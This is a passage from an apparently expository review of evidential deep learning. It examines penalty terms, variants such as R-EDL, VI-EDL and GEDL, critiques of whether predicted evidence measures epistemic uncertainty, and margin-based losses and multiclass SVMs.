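As a side effect, the penalty pulls the class probabilities towards an even split, as the last column shows. At λ = 0.1, a perfectly trained network gives a probability of only 0.55 to a class that is certain. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class does too.

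For the 60/40 input, λ = 0.1 gives the Dirichlet (7, 5), the same as the Bayesian update on ten labels. With the penalty, the loss is 0.775 at (7, 5) and 0.948 at (600, 400) (own calculations), which reverses the earlier order. But the result agrees with Bayes' rule only for a sample of ten, because the designer's choice of λ in effect fixes the sample size at 1/λ. After ten thousand labels in the same proportion, Bayes' rule gives (6001, 4001), while the loss is still lowest at (7, 5).

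This result depends on several assumptions:

- The network is flexible enough to output any Dirichlet at each input separately, and training reaches the minimum.
- The loss is the population loss, an average over the true label probabilities and not over a finite sample.
- The input lies within the training distribution.

Without the second assumption, a network that memorises a finite training set puts all the evidence for each input on the observed label, as if that label were certain, but the total is still 1/λ. The third assumption matters more for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because the loss has no term for them and the evidence they receive depends on how the network extrapolates.

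A real network meets the first assumption only roughly, so its evidence will vary around 1/λ. The excess loss at any other Dirichlet is λ times its divergence from the optimum. A smaller λ therefore raises the optimal evidence and also reduces the excess loss for a given divergence from the optimum.

### What the 2018 penalty does in trained networks

In their 2024 paper on essential and nonessential settings, Chen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the 2018 penalty and measured the average evidence per image, both for the original method with expected squared error and for Re-EDL, their simplified version.

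| Method | Penalty | True-class evidence | Wrong-class evidence | Evidence on OOD images | Accuracy (%) | OOD detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 282.85 | 1.74 | 28.95 | 88.48 | 82.32 |
| Original | No | 1122.65 | 49.13 | 470.99 | 90.20 | 84.50 |
| Re-EDL | Yes | 69.80 | 0.61 | 9.52 | 90.09 | 83.73 |
| Re-EDL | No | 829.51 | 31.56 | 302.34 | 90.13 | 85.46 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the evidence for wrong classes. In the original method, the penalty also reduced the true class's evidence by three quarters, although it does not act on that evidence directly. Chen and colleagues explain that the loss mainly targets the class probabilities, so a network with little evidence for the wrong classes needs less evidence for the true class.

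OOD detection was about two points worse with the penalty in both methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, because the true class's share of the evidence rose from about 96% to over 99%, and partly to the loss of the information in wrong-class evidence. The averages in the table do not support this explanation by themselves. With the penalty, the original method gave familiar images 9.8 times as much evidence as OOD images, compared with 2.5 times without it (own calculations). The detection score depends on how individual images rank, which averages do not show.

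In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the penalty did make networks more robust to noisy test images, an effect they compare to that of ordinary weight regularisation. It could also raise accuracy slightly when its coefficient was carefully tuned.

### Changing the prior weight and the data term

An earlier paper by the same group, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, kept the 2018 penalty and changed two other parts of the method. One was the prior weight W, which Sensoy and colleagues had set equal to the number of classes. R-EDL makes it adjustable, so that

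α_k = e_k + W/K.

In the paper's example, one of 100 classes has 100 units of evidence and the others have none. The usual rule α_k = e_k + 1 gives the favoured class a probability of only 101/200, or about one half. With W/K = 0.1, the value the paper uses for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the same evidence gives 0.91 (own calculation).

W sets the scale of the evidence. If all the evidence is on one class, that class's mean probability depends only on the ratio of the evidence to W. With ten classes, reducing W/K from 1 to 0.1 lowers the Dirichlet strength needed for a mean of 0.99 from 900 to 90 (own calculation).

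R-EDL also changes the data term, dropping the variance from the expected squared error and keeping only the squared error of the Dirichlet mean. Chen and colleagues correctly object that the variance term rewards ever more evidence for the true class, but the remaining term does too, because the mean reaches certainty only with infinite evidence. With ten classes, the usual prior and plenty of evidence for the true class, the variance accounts for only about a sixth of the loss (own calculation). Dropping it therefore leaves most of the reward for extra evidence on clearly labelled images. The change matters more on ambiguous images, where the error of the mean gives no reward for extra evidence once the mean is right.

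In R-EDL, the total evidence depends on W and, through the 2018 penalty, on how ambiguous the labels are. It still has no upper limit when the label is certain.

Making both changes raised the reported AUPR from the original method's 79.12% to 85.00% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's street-view house numbers as OOD inputs and vacuity as the score. Dropping only the variance term gave 83.24%, and changing only the prior weight gave 84.04%. The gains from the two changes overlap, and the three modified versions differ by no more than the variation between runs. In a test with ten classes and five training images per class, making both changes raised AUPR from 76.28% to 83.37%, and either change alone achieved most of that gain.

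Part of R-EDL's improvement over the original method may come from a weak baseline. In the R-EDL paper, the original method reached 83.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and R-EDL reached 90.09%. When the same group later retrained the baselines under consistent settings, the original method reached 88.48%.

CIFAR-10 accuracy varied by at most 0.2 points for W/K between 0.06 and 0.5, but fell to 83.11% at 0.01.

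Re-EDL also drops the KL penalty, leaving only the squared error of the Dirichlet mean. At an ambiguous input, this loss does not determine the total evidence, which depends instead on W, on the weights that inputs share, and on how long training lasts. In the table above, removing the penalty raised Re-EDL's total evidence on familiar images from about 70 to 861 and improved its detection score by 1.7 points, with almost no change in accuracy.

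Chen and colleagues conclude that evidential learning is useful because of how it computes probabilities. Replacing the softmax with softplus evidence plus a constant improved OOD detection by more than four points, whether the loss was ordinary cross-entropy or squared error. The constant matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged but can change (e_k + W/K)/S. This fits the results of Hayta and colleagues, whose plug-in losses also work without averaging over the Dirichlet.

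### Two Bayesian versions from 2026

Two papers from 2026 return to a penalty on the whole Dirichlet. Both derive it from variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, here the Dirichlets that the network can output.

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) object that the 2018 penalty does not constrain the evidence for the true class. A network can then lower its loss by making its internal features larger, and an unusual image that produces large features will receive a lot of evidence. Their method, VI-EDL, penalises the evidence for every class but keeps the expected squared error as its data term, so the formula α_k = 1 + η_k/λ does not apply exactly.

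The difference can be large because squared error rewards evidence only weakly. Tang and colleagues give a penalty weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. With that weight, ten classes and no uncertainty about the label, their loss is lowest at about 0.35 units of evidence, compared with 2 units under expected cross-entropy (own calculations). Elsewhere in the paper they list only candidate weights of 0.1 or less, so it is unclear how much evidence they were aiming for.

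VI-EDL also limits evidence through the design of the network. It compares the direction of an image's feature vector with a learned prototype for each class:

e_k = softplus(γ × (cosine similarity − m)).

The length of the feature vector no longer affects the evidence, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)). Training adjusts both γ and m, so this cap is not fixed in advance. The total evidence in VI-EDL depends on the penalty weight, the cap and how closely an image matches the prototypes.

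With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data, Tang and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.62% for VI-EDL, 90.92% for Re-EDL and 80.38% for the original method. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, VI-EDL misclassified 19.11% of SVHN images as familiar, compared with 57.70% for Re-EDL. CIFAR-100 images were harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 images. AUROC was nearly equal (87.55% for VI-EDL and 87.40% for Re-EDL), but at the same threshold VI-EDL misclassified 65.61% of CIFAR-100 images as familiar, compared with 57.74% for Re-EDL.

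The penalty accounts for only part of VI-EDL's advantage. With the penalty but no prototype layer, AUROC on SVHN was 82.52%, lower than Re-EDL's. The prototype layer alone gave 81.51%, and a network with neither gave 33.32%. The network with neither also classified only 66.93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, 15 percentage points below the original evidential method in the same paper. Because this baseline is so weak, the ablation probably overstates what each component adds.

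Tang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the rule α_k = e_k + 1. They derive an upper bound on the error on new data. This bound increases with the prior parameters, so they conclude that 1 is the best value. But they consider only prior parameters of at least 1, so the argument does not count against R-EDL's value of 0.1.

Liu and colleagues' method, GEDL, keeps expected cross-entropy as the data term, so the closed form applies to it directly, but both constants in the closed form now vary. The prior weight W falls from K when there is no evidence towards 0.5 as evidence grows. The number of observations each label stands for, 1/λ, starts high and falls as the network's Dirichlet strengths accumulate over training, but never drops below 1.

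With ten classes and the settings that Liu and colleagues report, the schedule brings 1/λ to its floor of 1 within the first 43 of 200 epochs, even if the strength counts only once per epoch. From then on, the optimum for every well-fitted input is a single unit of evidence, with W at about 1.36 and a vacuity (here W/S) of about 0.58 (own calculations). Liu and colleagues accept the criticism, made by Shen and colleagues (2024) among others, that evidential uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data. They interpret this uncertainty as distributional, in Malinin and Gales's sense, rather than as uncertainty about the network's weights.

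GEDL's results vary more than those of earlier methods. With vacuity as the score, its AUPR for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 92.56%, with a standard deviation of 6.02 points over five runs, compared with 85.00% for R-EDL. Against CIFAR-100, GEDL scored 85.42% and R-EDL 87.73%. Pandey and Yu's method, which adds a term to raise the true class's evidence, reached 89.92% on SVHN in a single run in the same comparison, close to GEDL's result even though GEDL restrains evidence.

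In a separate ablation, Liu and colleagues added GEDL's components one at a time and measured how well the highest class probability separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Extending the penalty to the whole Dirichlet raised AUPR from 85.98% to 87.33% but lowered accuracy from 89.06% to 86.83%. The schedule for λ recovered the lost accuracy and raised AUPR to 89.22%. The adaptive prior weight gave the largest gain, raising AUPR to 93.63%. This is well above the full method's five-run average of 89.26% on the same task, so the size of each component's effect is uncertain.

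## Whether predicted evidence measures lack of knowledge

Scores computed from a Dirichlet, such as vacuity and mutual information, measure epistemic uncertainty only if they behave as a lack of knowledge should. Critics of evidential learning apply two tests. Uncertainty about familiar inputs should shrink as training data accumulate and vanish in the limit. It should also match how much the fitted model would change if it were retrained on a fresh training set from the same source. A poll's margin of error passes both tests, since it falls with the number of respondents and describes how much repeated polls would differ. Evidential networks trained in the usual way fail both. Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept this, and the dispute is largely about whether it matters in practice.

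### What a label can reveal

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, trace the failure to the training data. An ordinary classifier can learn class probabilities from labels because each label is drawn from the true class probabilities, and because cross-entropy and squared error are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

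Learning a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities) in the same way would require a sample of different probability vectors drawn from it for the same input. No such sample can exist, because the true class probabilities at an input are fixed. The second-order distribution describes what the learner believes about those probabilities, and the data contain no correct belief to learn from. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a fix, also starts from the absence of uncertainty labels to train on.

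The critique assumes that a training label carries information about the class probabilities but none about how uncertain the learner is of them. It also assumes that the training loss depends only on the predicted distribution and a label. If both assumptions hold, the loss cannot reward a network for reporting this uncertainty correctly, and the level of uncertainty that minimises the loss must depend on something else, such as the form of the loss or the weight of a penalty.

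Expected cross-entropy is minimised by unlimited evidence, whether there are ten labels or ten million. Bengs and colleagues prove that every convex loss averaged over the predicted distribution has the same problem. The average is lowest when all the distribution's weight is on the single probability vector that best fits the labels. The proof covers second-order distributions of any shape, so the problem is not specific to the Dirichlet.

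### Penalties and sample size

A penalty that pulls the output towards the flat distribution prevents this collapse. To judge the result, Bengs and colleagues set two requirements. The expected uncertainty must never rise as the sample grows and must fall at some point, and the predicted distribution must converge to a point at the true probabilities. They present two theorems showing that the distribution does not converge to the truth if the penalty weight λ is too large, and is a single point at every sample size if λ is too small.

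The second theorem is wrong. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found that the proofs of both theorems set the differential entropy of a point mass to zero, when it is minus infinity. A point mass therefore has infinite loss for any positive λ, so it is not the optimum even when λ is small. The correction strengthens the other theorem, because for every positive λ the distribution does not converge to a point.

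The loss can also violate the requirement that uncertainty should not rise with more data. With expected cross-entropy, a penalty on the whole Dirichlet and λ = 0.1, the loss after one toss of a fair coin is lowest at (11, 1) or (1, 11). As tosses accumulate, the optimum approaches (6, 6). Vacuity stays at 0.17 throughout, but the expected variance of the probability of heads rises with every toss. The corresponding standard deviation rises from 0.077 after one toss towards 0.139 (own calculations).

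Bengs and colleagues also simulated coin tosses, using squared error and mixtures of two Dirichlets. The table gives the average entropy, in bits, of the best distribution for a fair coin. An entropy of 0 means the distribution is concentrated at a single point, and 9.97 means it is flat.

| Penalty weight λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
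| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Uncertainty clearly decreases with sample size in the lower three rows, although Bengs and colleagues conclude that it does not. The last three entries for λ = 10 equal the entropies of normal distributions with variance λ/(2N), where N is the number of tosses (own calculation). These distributions are optimal if the loss adds up the squared errors of all the tosses but counts the penalty only once. The loss that Bengs and colleagues analyse, like the one used in evidential training, counts the penalty once for every toss. With λ = 0.1 and equal numbers of heads and tails, that loss would give an entropy of about 9.7 bits at every sample size (own calculation). The simulation therefore probably used a different loss from the one in the theorems, so it is not evidence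 for or against them.

Evidential training lacks a penalty that counts once for the whole dataset. Such a penalty would lose influence as data accumulate, as a Bayesian prior does. Bengs and colleagues note that evidential training in effect has one prior per training example, so the prior's influence never fades. They consider lowering the penalty's weight, λ, as the dataset grows, but object that the designer would then be setting the learner's uncertainty. In image classification, a single λ also cannot reflect that some images resemble thousands of training examples and others only a few.

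### Whether a better loss could exist

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers extended the definition of a proper scoring rule to predictions that are themselves distributions over probabilities. They argue that virtually no loss is proper in this sense, even assuming that a true second-order distribution exists.

If a machine draws a coin's probability of heads from a Dirichlet and then tosses the coin once, the chance of heads is one half whether the Dirichlet is (1, 1) or (100, 100). A loss that depends only on the prediction and the toss therefore has the same expected value in both cases, so the same prediction minimises it in both, and that prediction cannot be correct for both. Two tosses of the same coin would help to distinguish the cases, because they agree with probability 0.67 under (1, 1) and 0.50 under (100,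 100) (own calculations).

Shen and colleagues reply that the result covers only losses that score a prediction against labels. If one can construct a sensible target distribution, a network can learn it by minimising a divergence from that target. They therefore accept that labels alone are not enough. Their argument works for methods that have such a target, but not for the usual evidential loss, which still depends only on a prediction and a label. The usual loss does have a target, but the designer constructs it from the label and λ.

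### A target that ignores the number of examples

Shen and colleagues show that several losses with different motivations share that target, which is the optimum derived in the previous section, α_k = 1 + η_k/λ. The later prior networks minimise a divergence from it, with an extra term for OOD inputs. Posterior networks reach it by minimising expected cross-entropy with an entropy penalty. Belief matching, a method based on variational inference, uses a divergence penalty instead. Squared error fits the same scheme if the penalty covers the whole Dirichlet and one treats the label as a Gaussian observation, although the target then has no simple formula.

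The target and its mutual information do not depend on the size of the training set. With ten classes and labels that are certain, the mutual information at the cross-entropy target is 0.19 nats for λ = 0.1 and 0.035 nats for λ = 0.01 (own calculations).

The aleatoric part is also wrong. It should be zero when the label never varies, but the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the target is 1.49 nats for λ = 0.1 and 0.43 nats for λ = 0.01 (own calculations). So the penalty weight λ determines both kinds of uncertainty.

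Only an ideal network would match this target exactly, so Shen and colleagues tested trained networks. They trained on datasets of increasing size and measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out examples. Accuracy rose, while mutual information stayed almost constant and did not approach zero. In a second experiment, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ although the data were the same.

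The analysis includes posterior networks, whose formula for the evidence explicitly contains the number of training examples. More data still need not increase the evidence, because the loss pulls the total evidence at familiar inputs towards 1/λ, and the learned density can adjust to compensate for the larger count.

Shen and colleagues also varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and found that smaller values always gave better OOD detection. They conclude that evidential networks learn to give familiar inputs a large total evidence, and are better understood as OOD detectors than as measures of uncertainty.

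### Comparing evidence with retrained networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) turned retraining into an explicit standard in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Their reference distribution describes how an ordinary classifier's prediction at a given input varies when it is trained on different random datasets of size N. They do not claim that this distribution is the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the network's design and the training procedure. They argue that an evidential network of the same design should predict a distribution close to it.

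For a fair coin, one can calculate the reference distribution directly. The table compares its standard deviation with those of the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior and the Dirichlet that minimises expected cross-entropy with λ = 0.01. The last two columns assume equal numbers of heads and tails (own calculations).

| Tosses | Spread across retrained models | Bayesian update | Penalised evidential loss |
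|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

The evidential loss gives the right uncertainty for 100 tosses because λ = 0.01 corresponds to 100 observations. It understates the uncertainty by a factor of about three for ten tosses and overstates it tenfold for 10,000.

Jürgens and colleagues tested small neural networks on a problem with two classes and a single input x. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, where the probability of class 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back. They approximated the reference distribution by training 100 ordinary networks on fresh datasets, then compared it with the output of evidential networks for x from 0 to 1, including the upper half, which had no training data.

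With an expected loss and no penalty, the 95% intervals of the evidential networks shrank to almost zero width. In a longer run on 1,000 examples, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. The mismatch appeared with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, and with all six penalty weights the researchers tried, from 0 to 0.5.

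The marginal likelihood loss, which does not determine the Dirichlet's strength, failed differently. The estimated parameters varied widely across 40 runs that differed only in their initial weights. Adding a penalty reduced the variation considerably.

Their formal result for penalised losses is weaker than these experiments. It shows that, for any source of data, the predicted distribution differs from the reference at some penalty weight and some input. A badly chosen weight is enough to make that true. More usefully, the proof shows that the penalty weight λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training inputs, and the network can only divide this total among them. Nothing ties the total to the variation between retrained models.

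### Whether a ranking is enough

Jürgens and colleagues themselves offer the most common defence, which is that detecting OOD inputs, resisting manipulated inputs and choosing which examples to label next require only that one input score higher than another. They think this probably explains why evidential methods perform well on such tasks. Anyone who makes this defence accepts both premises of the critique and its conclusion that the amount of evidence is arbitrary, and disputes only that users need the amount to be right.

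This position is reasonable for OOD detection, but it does not explain why the ranking should be right. With a penalty on the whole Dirichlet, the optimal vacuity is the same for every familiar input, so any ranking in a trained network comes from how the network falls short of the optimum and how it extrapolates to new inputs. Both may be related to the number of similar training examples, but the loss does not guarantee that relationship.

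The defence also fails where the size of the score matters. For example, a hospital cannot use vacuity to tell whether another thousand scans would make its classifier more certain when vacuity stays the same as data accumulate.

### Evidence as a heuristic

Some defenders go further and give up the claim that the method measures epistemic uncertainty exactly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) attributes this view to Nis Meinert and colleagues, who studied evidential regression, the version of the method for numerical outputs. On this view, practitioners should treat evidential outputs as a useful heuristic and a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Meinert also co-wrote the comparison with retrained networks, so the heuristic view and the critique are compatible.

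Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis apply the heuristic to search engines. Their model treats the probability of a click as the product of two others, the probability that a user looks at a given position in the results and the probability that the user finds the item there attractive. It predicts a beta distribution, a two-class Dirichlet, for each. They show that their training objective is highest when every distribution has collapsed to a point. They suggest that in practice an entropy term and early stopping prevent this collapse and can leave a useful proxy, so the method relies on training not reaching the objective's incorrect optimum.

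Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis also report that, on simulated clicks from two search datasets, the evidential model predicted test clicks better than a model with single estimates, as measured by log-likelihood over 15 runs. The evidential model converged in about 100 epochs, whereas the other had not converged after 1,200. They suspect that the evidential model benefits from a more neutral starting point, since it can begin with nearly flat distributions.

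Such a gain is a good reason to use the model for predicting clicks, even without a theory of uncertainty. But the likelihood of clicks measures how well the model predicts, and it can improve even if the width of the distributions is unrelated to lack of knowledge. The researchers had no standard way to evaluate the widths. They inspected plots for the five positions, where the best version of the model centred its distributions near the true values.

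The critics accept that evidential methods often perform well. Bengs and colleagues say the reasons for the good results in the literature are not always clear, and Shen and colleagues still recommend the methods as efficient tools for specific tasks such as OOD detection. The disagreement is over whether success at a task supports the epistemic interpretation. I think the critics have the better case, because a score can separate two datasets without measuring how much the network has learned about either.

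### Calibration of the whole distribution

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test that requires neither retraining nor a growing dataset. With two classes, a model is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, for example, 70% of all inputs with a predicted probability of 0.7 belong to the positive class. Hoarau's epistemic calibration applies this condition separately to each group of inputs that receive the same second-order distribution. Suppose two equally large groups both have an average prediction of 0.7, but one receives a wide distribution and the other a narrow one. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second are positive, the model passes the ordinary test but fails the epistemic one.

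Hoarau also gives an equivalent condition, that probabilities drawn from the predicted distribution must have an average squared distance from the observed frequency equal to the distribution's variance. This average is always the variance plus the squared difference between the frequency and the mean, so the condition holds whenever the mean equals the frequency, whatever the variance. It therefore doesn't test whether the network reports the right amount of uncertainty. For a fair coin, (1, 1) and (100, 100) both satisfy it (own calculation).

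Hoarau proves a related result, that in an epistemically calibrated model the spread adds no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. Failing the test is a reason to distrust a model's probabilities, but passing it does not show that the spread reflects lack of knowledge.

Hoarau's experiments do not include evidential networks. On CIFAR-10, split into ten one-class-against-the-rest problems, networks that randomly switch off units or connections were well calibrated in the new sense. Random forests did worst among the methods Hoarau designed the test for. The evidential target described by Shen and colleagues would fail the test because its mean differs from the true probability. With two classes and λ = 0.1, the penalty turns a true probability of 0.9 into a prediction of 0.83 (own calculation).

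A 2026 position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, which Hoarau discusses, raises a problem for the retraining standard as well. Disagreement between retrained models reflects only the variance part of epistemic error, not the bias part. If every retrained model makes the same mistake, they agree and the reference distribution is narrow, so a model that matched it would still leave the user unaware of the mistake.

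### What the proposed repairs add

If the labels do not contain the missing information, a repair has to bring it in from somewhere else, which a more flexible distribution does not do. Ni and colleagues list one such variant, F-EDL, which replaces the Dirichlet with a broader family. A mixture of two Dirichlets can have one peak for an image being certainly a cat and another for it being certainly a dog, which a single Dirichlet with evidence for both cannot. But by the same argument as before, a mixture's unpenalised expected loss is lowest when the distribution is concentrated at a single point, and a richer shape adds no information about how much the fitted model would vary.

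Ni and colleagues replace probability with possibility theory. A possibility function gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the highest value must be 1. The values need not sum to 1, so total ignorance means that every hypothesis has a plausibility of 1. The plausibility of a set of network weights depends on its training loss, and the best-fitting weights have a plausibility of 1. A prediction at an input is as plausible as the best-fitting weights that produce it.

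In principle, this reference depends on the amount of data. Suppose half the tosses of a coin have come up heads. The plausibility that the true probability of heads is 0.7 is then 0.42 after ten tosses and 0.0002 after a hundred (own calculations). But computing the reference requires a search over all possible weights, which is impractical for a large network. Ni and colleagues obtain a simple formula by assuming a network of very high capacity, and their published code computes each example's loss from the network's output, that example's label and a penalty weight. This loss matches a reference based on the likelihood of one label (own derivation), so it does not include the sample size. Their reported results equal or exceed those of other second-order methods, but the training loss uses no more information than the usual evidential losses.

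Distillation first trains several ordinary networks, then trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that fits their predictions. For each input, the single network sees a sample of probability vectors, the kind of data that Bengs and colleagues said labels could not provide. If the networks give a class an average probability of 0.7, the Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a strength of 524 when their standard deviation is 0.02 and 4.25 when it is 0.2 (own calculations).

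The information the Dirichlet carries depends on how the networks differ. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, an earlier method of this kind, uses networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, so its Dirichlet reflects variation in the training process. Another method switches off random units in a single network. Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation, which trains each network on a different random subset of the data. This method comes closest of the three to the retraining standard because its networks differ in their training examples.

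In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the uncertainty from bootstrap distillation behaved as epistemic uncertainty should as the amount of training data varied. Bootstrap distillation and the distilled ensemble also detected OOD inputs and misclassified images better than the usual evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues leave a formal proof that the uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data to future work. They also assume that, as data accumulate, the networks' predictions will converge on familiar inputs but still differ on unfamiliar ones.

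Like an evidential network, the distilled network needs only one pass for each prediction. But it takes more computation to train, because all the networks in the ensemble must be trained first.

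## Margins, support vector machines and what ordinary training already does

One argument from 2026 is that evidential training pushes a classifier towards a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundaries lie as far as possible from the training examples. This claim is hard to judge without some background, because researchers use "margin" for several quantities and ordinary cross-entropy training already favours large margins under certain conditions.

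### Four quantities called a margin

The worst-case margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The summed margin adds up the differences between the true class's logit and each other logit. With two classes there is only one difference, so the two margins are equal, but with three or more they can have opposite signs. If the logits are (5, 6, −20) and class 1 is the true one, the differences are −1 and 25. The network wrongly predicts class 2 and the worst-case margin is −1, but the summed margin is 24.

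The summed margin is K times the amount by which the true class's logit exceeds the average of all K logits (own calculation). A network can therefore raise it by lowering the logit of a class that already has a negligible probability. Changing the third logit from −20 to −100 raises the summed margin to 104 but leaves the prediction wrong. The ordinary cross-entropy stays at 1.31, because it depends almost entirely on the gap between the true class's logit and the higher logit of the predicted class. For the logits (5, 4, 4), the summed margin is only 2, but the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is 0.55 (own calculations).

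Both margins depend on the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, the logit of class k is w_k · x, the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the class's weight vector w_k and the input x. Doubling all the weights turns the logits (5, 6, −20) into (10, 12, −40), so the worst-case margin becomes −2 and the summed margin becomes 48. The boundary between two classes consists of the inputs that give them equal logits. Equal logits stay equal when doubled, so no boundary moves and no prediction changes. Only the stated confidence changes. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, doubling the weights raises the softmax probability of the predicted class from 0.88 to 0.98 (own calculation).

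Dividing a margin by the size of the weights removes this dependence. For a linear classifier, the divisor is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Networks with several layers need a different divisor. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, where L is often the number of layers. Doubling the weights of such a three-layer network multiplies its logits by eight, so Lyu and Li divide the margin by the norm raised to the power L.

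The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. For a correctly classified input and a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary with class j is

(z_y − z_j)/‖w_y − w_j‖,

and the smallest of these values is the distance that matters. The closest rival by logit is not always the closest in space. If an input beats class 2 by 2 and class 3 by 3, while ‖w_1 − w_2‖ is 1 and ‖w_1 − w_3‖ is 3, the boundary with class 3 is nearer, at a distance of 1 against 2 (own calculation). Deep networks have no such formula, but Lyu and Li point out that the normalised margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, is a lower bound on the distance.

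| Quantity | Definition | When a linear classifier's weights double |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin | True class's logit minus the largest other logit | Doubles |
| Summed margin | Sum of the differences from all other logits | Doubles |
| Normalised margin | Either of the above, divided by the size of the weights | Unchanged |
| Distance to the boundary | Smallest change to the input that alters the prediction | Unchanged |

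### Losses built from differences of logits

Wang and Scott (2024), in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification*, describe a large family of losses that use only the differences z_y − z_j and treat all classes alike. They call these PERM losses, for "permutation equivariant and relative margin-based". Ordinary cross-entropy belongs to the family, since it equals

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_j))).

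So does the Crammer–Singer hinge loss, which is zero if the true class beats every other class by at least 1, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall:

max_{j≠y} max(0, 1 − (z_y − z_j)).

Expected cross-entropy depends on more than the difference between the logits. With exponential evidence and two classes, it is 0.833 at the logits (0, 0) and 0.695 at (5, 5), although the difference is zero in both cases (own calculation).

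Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016), in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, compare the ways SVMs combine several differences into one loss. The Crammer–Singer machine takes the largest shortfall, whereas the Weston–Watkins machine adds the shortfalls up. Adding shortfalls differs from adding margins because a large lead over one class cannot make up for trailing another. For example, if class 1 is correct and the logits are (5, 6, −20), the shortfalls are 2 against class 2 and 0 against class 3, so both losses equal 2 despite the large lead over class 3.

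One machine in their comparison does let a large lead over one class compensate for trailing another. Multi-class maximum margin regression requires the logits to sum to zero and applies the hinge loss only to the true class's logit, which under that constraint equals the summed margin divided by K. If the first class is the true one, shifting the logits (5, 6, −20) to sum to zero gives (8, 9, −17), and the loss is zero even though the prediction is wrong (own calculations). An SVM can therefore be built on either margin, so "approaches an SVM" is precise only if we specify which SVM.

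### The Crammer–Singer SVM and its support vectors

A two-class SVM looks for the boundary with the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, extended the idea to many classes in a single optimisation problem, where most earlier methods had split the task into several two-class problems. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. The problem is then to minimise

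‖w_1‖² + … + ‖w_K‖²

subject to w_{y_i} · x_i − w_k · x_i ≥ 1 for every training example i and every wrong class k, where y_i is the example's true class.

Finding the smallest weights that give a margin of at least 1 is equivalent to maximising the margin with the size of the weights fixed, because rescaling the weights turns one problem into the other. The margin here is the smallest across all wrong classes and all training examples. The normalised margin is this margin divided by the norm of all the weights, and each training example is at least the normalised margin divided by √2 away from any boundary of its class (own calculation).

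If the data are not separable, the constraints cannot all hold. In the usual version, which Lee and Lin describe in *A Study on L2-Loss (Squared Hinge-Loss) Multi-Class SVM*, each example may fall short of the required margin by an amount ξ_i ≥ 0. The objective becomes half the sum of squared weights plus C times the sum of the ξ_i, so a larger C penalises shortfalls more heavily.

To solve the separable problem, one attaches a multiplier a_ik ≥ 0 to each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint pushes on the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to the weights to zero gives

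w_k = Σ_i α_ik x_i,

so each weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. The coefficient α_ik is −a_ik if k is a wrong class for example i. For the true class it is the sum of that example's multipliers. Each example therefore adds some multiple of its input to its own class's weights and subtracts the same total from the weights of its rivals.

Many coefficients are exactly zero because of complementary slackness, which requires that, at the optimum, each multiplier times the amount by which its constraint is exceeded is zero. If a dog image's score for "dog" exceeds its score for "truck" by more than 1, the multiplier for that constraint is zero, and removing the constraint would not change the solution. If the correct class outscores every other class by more than 1, all the example's coefficients are zero. The examples with at least one non-zero coefficient are the support vectors,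 and they alone determine the classifier.

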